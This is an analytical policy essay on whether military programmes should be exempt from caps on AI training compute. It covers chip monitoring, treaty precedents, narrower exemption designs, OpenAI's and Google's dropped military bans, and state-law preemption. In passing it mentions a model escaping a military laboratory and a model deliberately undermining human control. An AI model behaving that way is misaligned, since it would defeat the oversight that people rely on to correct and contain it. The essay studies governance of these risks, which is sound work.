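
Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are technically feasible because only a few companies make the essential parts of AI chips, and inspectors can have a monitored site's power cut off if other checks fail.

Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot a site that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government hides a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection. They estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have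 no known owner.

A military exemption would make a cap on training compute harder to enforce, both for known chips and for hidden ones. Foreign inspectors could not cut the power at an exempt base, so known chips would no longer be easy to control. If a satellite found a suspicious cooling plant on a base, the owner could call it exempt and refuse to answer questions.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. If Epoch's count is right, the remaining 1 per cent is about 200,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in two weeks if someone could gather them in one place. The argument about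 keeping pace is also weaker under a fixed cap, because the transparent projects would have to stop at the cap and a covert or exempt project could eventually pass them.

Some checks reveal little about what a military is doing:

- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the content of its work.
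- Inspectors could measure a site's electricity, heat and network traffic from outside. This would show roughly how much computing it does, but a weather simulation might look much like a training run.
- Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could check that a military cluster has only slow connections without seeing its data.

Rerunning part of a declared training job would give better evidence, but inspectors would need the code and data, which a military would be least willing to share.

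Armed forces have accepted intrusive inspections by rivals before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles but not enter the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the treaty on conventional forces in Europe had verification measures similar to those for nuclear weapons. However, the missiles and tanks covered by these treaties are easier to count than computations.

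### Three exemptions that governments negotiated

The best-documented precedent is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The Pentagon feared that the caps would restrict its operations abroad. Negotiators agreed to leave emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation, civilian as well as military, out of national totals. They also left out emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Countries were to report both separately.

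Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator of the Kyoto Protocol, told a Senate committee in February 1998 that his team had worked with the Defense Department before and during the conference, and had "achieved everything they outlined as necessary" to protect military operations. His testimony documents the Pentagon's influence by linking its requests to the result. But meeting those requests did not secure American participation. The United States never ratified the protocol, mainly because the Senate objected to the cost and to the lack of targets for developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Other countries still had the exemption, and military emissions remain poorly reported.

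The rules on naval reactor fuel are narrower. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The agency's standard agreement, from the early 1970s, lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as powering a submarine. The country must first make an arrangement with the agency, disclose the material's quantity and composition, and promise not to use the material for weapons. Inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency may not demand classified knowledge of the military activity.

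Histories usually trace the clause to governments, such as Italy's and the Netherlands', that were interested in nuclear-powered ships. No country used it for about half a century. Australia and Brazil have since opened talks with the agency. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, and Brazil is developing its own. A submarine reactor can contain hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so a small accounting error could conceal enough for one.

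The nuclear safeguards rule that lets states withdraw submarine fuel from inspection is the closest precedent for an AI exemption, because inspectors learn how much material has left their control without learning what the military does with it. But an AI model is harder to account for than uranium, because copies of it can be on a classified network and in a company's data centre at the same time.

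The third case is domestic. In April 2002, the Pentagon asked Congress to relax six environmental laws that it said were restricting military training. Congress relaxed the law on migratory birds for the military later that year. The Pentagon pressed for the other changes in 2003, and that year's defence act changed the laws on endangered species and marine mammals. Congress refused to relax the laws on air pollution, hazardous waste and contaminated sites, although the Pentagon kept asking.

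The written proposal and the resulting statutes show that this is another case of documented influence. The evidence that the exemptions were needed was weaker. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the services' readiness data did not show how much such restrictions had harmed training, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency told senators in 2003 that she knew of no training mission the restrictions were holding up.

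The changes were also narrower than a blanket exemption. A base's own conservation plan could replace a protected habitat designation, but only if the Interior Secretary found that the plan benefited the species. The Defense Secretary could exempt activities from the marine mammal law for up to two years at a time. The Pentagon used that power for six months in 2006, for an exercise near Hawaii, and for two years from January 2007, for sonar training. Opponents could see when the Pentagon exempted an activity, but they would not be able to see when it exempted a classified training run.

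### Whether major powers would refuse to join without one

The case for an exemption is that governments expect AI to affect the outcome of wars, and a country that obeyed a cap that covered its armed forces could lose to one that cheated. Cheating would be hard to detect because hidden clusters are hard to find. No president would want to tell Congress that American forces had given up a capability that China might be developing secretly. On this view, the realistic choice is between a cap with an exemption and no cap, and a cap on civilian training would still slow most of the industry.

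Friedman raises the same problem in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, his criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan. He asks who would keep the technological lead and who would inspect infrastructure linked to the military. Washington would probably reject terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserved a clear American advantage as containment. A military exemption wouldn't resolve this dispute, because the country with more chips and better researchers would gain more from it.

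The argument against an exemption depends on the cap's purpose. Exempting well-guarded military systems weakens a cap fairly little if the aim is to keep dangerous models away from criminals. But Scher and colleagues intend the cap to prevent people from losing control of an AI system, and for that purpose it hardly matters who owns the system. A model that escapes from a military laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company, and perhaps more dangerous if it was trained to attack networks.

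An exemption would also encourage each side to assume the worst about the other. Chinese officials would see American researchers and chips moving into a military programme they could not inspect, and would expand their own. The race would continue, but the public would know less about it and fewer civilian safety researchers could study the leading models.

Major powers don't always insist on a military exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers armed forces and allows inspections, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Scher and colleagues report that countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bans military programmes, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme after joining. However, the powers had already concluded that chemical and biological weapons were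 of limited use to them, and no major military thinks that about AI.

A shared fear of losing control of AI could change that. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. If both governments came to believe this, each would see an exemption less as protection than as permission for the other to cause a disaster. Neither shows much sign of believing it yet.

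### Narrower designs

A quota would let each military keep a fixed number of uninspected chips. To prevent a military from reaching the cap within two years, the quota would have to be about 40 chips for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 4,000 for 10^26 and 40,000 for 10^27. It would also have to shrink as algorithms improved. Allies would need a rule against pooling their quotas, since NATO's 32 members with 4,000 chips each could together reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. A quota of 40 chips would be useless to a modern military, so quotas only suit a fairly high cap.

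Secret declarations would tell other governments, but not the public, where a military keeps its chips. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons included a similar classified exchange of site coordinates and diagrams. Keeping the declarations secret would protect military sites from terrorists and minor powers, while the main rival would still have something to check. A declaration only helps against cheating if the rival can inspect the site or compare the figures with its own intelligence. Congress would also need access to the American declarations to know what the Pentagon had promised.

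American officers inspecting American bases would already have the clearances, but China would have no reason to believe them. Their reports would be more credible if Chinese and American officers inspected each other's sites, though this would reveal some information about those sites to the other country. The Pentagon has experience with such inspections. In 1988 it created an agency to carry out inspections under the missile treaty and escort Soviet inspectors at American sites.

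A better compromise may be to exempt the use of models but not their training. A military could use as many chips as it liked to run any model that complied with the cap, for any lawful purpose, without telling inspectors what it asked the model to do. The connections between the chips would have to be slow enough to make large training runs impractical, and inspectors would check only those connections. This would protect most of what commanders need to keep secret. However, new training methods might make large runs practical even over slow connections. For that reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training across scattered clusters, and the restriction would have to apply to military laboratories too.

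A right to withdraw could also replace an exemption. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting countries withdraw from a cap on training compute in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. A country that saw an outsider start building could then leave in time to stay ahead. This would give a government much of the reassurance that an exemption would, but its rivals would know when it stopped complying. Keeping an exemption as well would weaken the notice period, because in four months a military with 10,000 exempt chips could complete about 40 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and one with 100,000 could complete four such runs.

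## Effects on AI policy and on company rules

Most AI weapons would fall outside American compute rules even without an exemption. The exemptions matter more for general-purpose models, and defence arguments have probably affected companies' own policies more than civilian law.

### Weapons below the thresholds

A drone that recognises tanks needs a single-purpose model that runs on a chip small enough for it to carry. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones whose models have only millions of weights, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a chip roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

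Such models fall far below the thresholds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an image-recognition model needs 10^10 operations to process a picture and three times as many to train on it. Training it on a million pictures, each shown 100 times, takes about 3 × 10^18 operations. The 10^26 threshold in the state laws is some 30 million times higher, and the 10^22 threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors' approval is more than 3,000 times higher.

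A compute threshold can cover the larger models that some military systems use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities. Nineteen are drones, vehicles, vessels and other hardware, which often have to run their models on board and so tend to use small ones. The other seven help with command, targeting and planning, and some of these use large language models.

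Gupta and Reddie contend that the most important AI applications in war are specialised systems, not frontier language models. Their claim fits the war in Ukraine better than the bombing of Iran. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing, including to identify targets. An exemption from a compute rule therefore matters for targeting support, intelligence analysis and hacking, but hardly matters for the small drones that do much of the killing.

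Gupta and Reddie prefer to regulate AI systems by what they can do. They consider a system weaponised if someone deliberately uses it, or could immediately use it, to cause bodily, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to help substantially with either. Government testers would measure specific skills, such as designing a new toxic molecule, writing a working exploit for flawed code, or recognising targets when sensors are failing. The Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds to match the results.

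The definition is very broad. It covers intelligence analysis and logistics, and any model that can write exploits for unknown software flaws would count as weaponised, whatever its developer intended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a narrower rule, with extra oversight for systems that need machine learning to work, pose risks specific to AI, and contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if they only advise. That would cover both the tank-spotting drone and the language model that drafts a target list.

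Either approach would make a military exemption far more valuable. Gupta and Reddie would apply their tests to "any actor seeking to deploy or export" advanced capabilities, which on a plain reading includes the Pentagon's suppliers. The Pentagon would have a strong reason to seek an exemption from a test of how well its drones find targets, whereas it has had little reason to seek one for them from a 10^26 threshold.

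### Whether compute rules suit commercial interests

*The LLM Mirage*, by Gupta and Reddie, also argues that Washington never settled on a definition of the harm its compute rules were meant to prevent, so officials could change the rules without showing that the danger had changed. They say the debate then became a negotiation over industrial advantage, in which the firms that own the infrastructure had the most say. Their main evidence is that the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule on commercial and diplomatic grounds and later approved H200 sales to China.

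The decisions happened as described, but the companies wanted different things. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers, moving more countries into the top one and removing the national caps on compute there, which he called applying "a commercial growth lens" (Lehane, 2025). Anthropic asked for some limits to be tighter, and Nvidia wanted the rule removed. The administration's decision suited Nvidia and went against both laboratories' requests. Anyone who attributes the decision to commercial interests has to explain why Nvidia's prevailed, and the arrival of a president who disliked the rule explains the timing at least as well.

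The Commerce Department at least partly defined the harm when it restricted chips in 2022, because it named specific military uses. It had not measured how much a given chip contributed to those uses. Such a measurement would have made the decision to allow H200 sales harder to defend, but it probably wouldn't have stopped a president who wanted them.

Gupta and Reddie add that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. This objection applies more to the diffusion rule, with its security requirements for approved cloud companies, than to the state laws. A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts every developer that can't afford a training run of that size, and California's heavier duties begin only at $500 million in revenue.

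Gupta and Reddie argue that Chinese companies can get around chip controls, citing Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 as leading models trained on compliant chips. But DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limits and which the government restricted a year later. That suggests the threshold was badly placed more than it suggests that compute is unimportant, and Gupta and Reddie don't claim that it is.

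The government has since moved some way towards Gupta and Reddie's proposal, because the June 2026 executive order selects models by a hacking test instead of by compute. But the NSA sets a classified cutoff, whereas Gupta and Reddie want the testers to publish how they build their benchmarks and to give outside researchers a role. They concede that companies could train their models to do well on the tests. The Defense Department and an industry programme at Berkeley helped fund their work, but this doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check.

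### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version dropped the general military ban but listed developing or using weapons as an example under a rule against harming oneself or others, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported.

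OpenAI said it wanted the policy to be clearer and more readable. It then added that it wanted to do some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Army Technology, the company was already working with DARPA and said the old wording was unclear about whether such projects were allowed.

OpenAI said that one reason it changed the rule was to make room for government work. This is good evidence that the reason was real, but it does not show that the Pentagon asked for the change. OpenAI was right that a ban on all military use also rules out harmless projects, but an exception for cyber defence would have solved that problem without removing the whole ban.

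In October 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the company's growing interest in defence customers. A week later, on the day President Biden signed NSM-25, OpenAI (2024) published its approach to national security. The company still barred everyone from using its technology to harm people or develop weapons, and it suggested military uses such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which the two companies justified by citing an "accelerating race between the United States and China", according to Information Age.

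By February 2026, OpenAI had narrowed its general ban to three "red lines". When it announced its agreement for classified work, it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. In principles published later that year, OpenAI attributed the change to new AI capabilities, better safeguards and the global threat environment. The Pentagon had also become an important customer by then.

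In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, for which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the company removed the list on February 4, 2025. The executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology for which governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks.

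| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No weapons or surveillance, among other things |
| Date of the change | January 10, 2024 | February 4, 2025 |
| Pentagon work before the change | Cybersecurity tools with DARPA | Project Maven, then a share of the 2022 cloud contracts |
| Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | June 2025, 17 months later | July 2025, 5 months later |
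| Agreement for any lawful use on classified networks | February 2026 | April 2026 |

The short gap between the end of Google's pledge and its July award may not mean that one led to the other. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google received its award together with Anthropic and xAI, so the date reflects the Pentagon's timetable as much as Google's. Google had also won its share of the cloud contracts while the pledge was in force, so the pledge had not kept it out of defence work.

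Competition with China was one of several pressures on Google that winter. DeepSeek had alarmed the American industry the week before. A new president had taken office, and Google had donated to his inauguration. Technology companies were abandoning other commitments his administration disliked, such as those on workforce diversity. OpenAI had partnered with Anduril and Anthropic with Palantir, which left Google as the outlier among leading developers.

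The rivals' deals probably mattered most, because they increased the disadvantage of keeping the pledge. Fear of China was much older. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, noted that Eric Schmidt had been warning for years that China might overtake the United States in AI.

Google employees also had less power than in 2018. According to The Next Web, more than 580 of them signed a letter against the classified agreement in April 2026, and Google confirmed the deal the next day. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the protest over Project Maven, when management gave in. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), relying on The Information for the terms, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

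Google has kept some limits, however. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It evidently still distinguishes between selling the military a general-purpose model and building a weapon, though it may not be able to tell whether the military observes that distinction when using the model on a classified network.

### Competition with China and state law

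Opponents of state AI laws have cited national security to argue against rules that mostly govern civilian work. In his March 2025 submission, Lehane wrote that state laws were giving China an advantage because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He warned that the burdens of these laws could weaken the economy and national security. He counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year.

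OpenAI proposed that developers volunteer for federal testing and share what they knew about risks. In return, they would get protection from state rules on frontier model security and easier routes to government contracts, including for national security work. Lehane cited California's SB 1047 as an example of such state rules, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it the previous September.

Lehane was right about enforcement, since a state can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou. But this difference matters only if the rules are costly enough to slow American companies down. Writing a safety framework and publishing reports, as California now requires, costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

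The argument for overriding state AI laws is even weaker for military work, because the California and New York laws address much of the defence concern. Both exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Congress has so far not accepted the argument. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. By November, Republicans were circulating new language, which their leaders hoped to attach to the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The defence act was a convenient vehicle because Congress passes one every year. Trump backed the attempt, but members of both parties resisted, and negotiators left the measure out of the December text, according to MeriTalk.

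Trump then turned to an executive order, writing that the country needed "only One Rulebook" to keep its lead in AI. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it could not repeal them. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. EPIC was still making that argument in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

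The idea has since gained Democratic support. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that combined the override of state laws with federal AI programmes (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, offers roughly the exchange OpenAI had suggested, but would make the federal duties mandatory.

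While Congress debated whether to override state AI laws, California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws on frontier AI. The argument about competition with China may have kept the override on the agenda, but companies would want one set of rules instead of fifty even if China had no AI industry. The best-known advocates of the override were the White House, Republican leaders and technology companies. There is no public sign that the Pentagon asked for it.

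### Arms-race language, speed and testing

In his January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, Pete Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and declared that "speed wins". He also attached orders to the language:

- Officials should approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".
- The department's AI office should rank a wide range of AI projects by speed and impact.
- A supplier's ability to meet the 30-day target for new models should be a main criterion for buying them.
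- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI should face a budget review.

Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that this wording turns a claim nobody outside the AI laboratories can check into an order nobody can question. Hegseth does assume there is a race instead of arguing for it. But he wrote both the wording and the orders, so the memo can't show whether the idea of a race led him to the orders or only helped him justify them.

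Language about competition doesn't seem to determine the policy, since two administrations accepted much the same premise and reached very different conclusions about testing. In its 2024 memorandum NSM-25, the Biden administration also warned that the country could lose ground to strategic competitors and told agencies to adopt AI faster, but it still required them to follow twelve safety practices for high-impact uses.

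It is also hard to tell whether the strategy sped anything up, because commercial models improved quickly in 2026 and the Pentagon would have bought many of them anyway. Figures on how long the department took to deploy new models before and after January would help, but the department does not have to publish them.

The evidence for weaker testing is firmer, because Trump rescinded the twelve practices and Hegseth's strategy treats testing as a possible blocker. In May 2025 Hegseth had also cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons by about half, but he justified that cut mainly by duplicated work and cost, not by a race. No public record shows that a test of a particular AI system was skipped because of the strategy.

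Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how an arms race could weaken testing. Governments don't know how much AI weapons will matter, so they overinvest for fear of falling behind, and they have a reason to try the weapons in combat. A targeting model trained in forests may then misidentify vehicles in a desert, and commanders may trust it too much to notice. This scenario is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much testing governments have given up.

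Fear of rivals has also led to tighter rules. It was the main reason for the 2022 chip controls, and worry about AI hacking led to the government's new tests of frontier models. The 2026 NDAA required Hegseth to write a department-wide AI security policy and mandated training to help staff recognise weaknesses specific to AI, MeriTalk reported. Google published a stricter frontier safety framework the same day it dropped its weapons pledge. The framework recommended stronger protection against theft of Google's models and addressed the risk of a model deliberately undermining human control.

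Under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, the four AI companies must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models so that the department can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this lets companies judge their own products, and that their forecasts so far have contained little evidence. Her objection is fair, although the developers know their unreleased models best.

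Most of these measures protect the United States against spies, hackers and unreliable products. They do much less to protect a person whom a military system wrongly identifies as a target, one of the harms the 2024 framework addressed.

### What would isolate lobbying as a cause

Showing that lobbying caused a change requires comparing cases in which the lobbying differed but little else did. The negotiations over the 2026 NDAA come fairly close to this, because the same negotiators considered the override of state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act in the same weeks. The White House and much of the technology industry failed to get the override, while the White House and Nvidia succeeded in stopping the GAIN AI Act.

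The difference may exist because blocking a measure in a negotiation is easier than adding one. If so, Nvidia's success is less impressive than it looks. Two measures are far too few to settle this, but a researcher could compare all the AI provisions proposed for several years' defence acts that companies supported or opposed, including the requests that failed.

New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, so the wording the three states' laws share is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A better test would compare California's exclusion of federal activity with the state's safety laws on subjects that defence companies did not lobby about. If those laws contain similar exclusions, legal caution is a more likely cause than lobbying. Dated drafts of SB 53 and the letters that companies and agencies sent about them would show whether anyone asked for the wording before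 it appeared.

The ideal study of company policies would compare laboratories that wanted Pentagon work with similar ones that did not, over the same months. This is difficult because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all signed agreements with the Pentagon. Internal records could partly make up for this by showing who proposed each change and whether a military customer had complained about the old rule.

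A researcher could measure the effect of arms-race language on testing by comparing AI projects covered by Hegseth's strategy with similar software projects outside it, before and after January 2026. If testing time fell equally for both, general pressure to cut bureaucracy would be the better explanation. If it fell only for the AI projects, the strategy probably contributed. Separating the effect of the strategy's language from that of its orders would require a further comparison with a military that gave similar orders without arms-race language.
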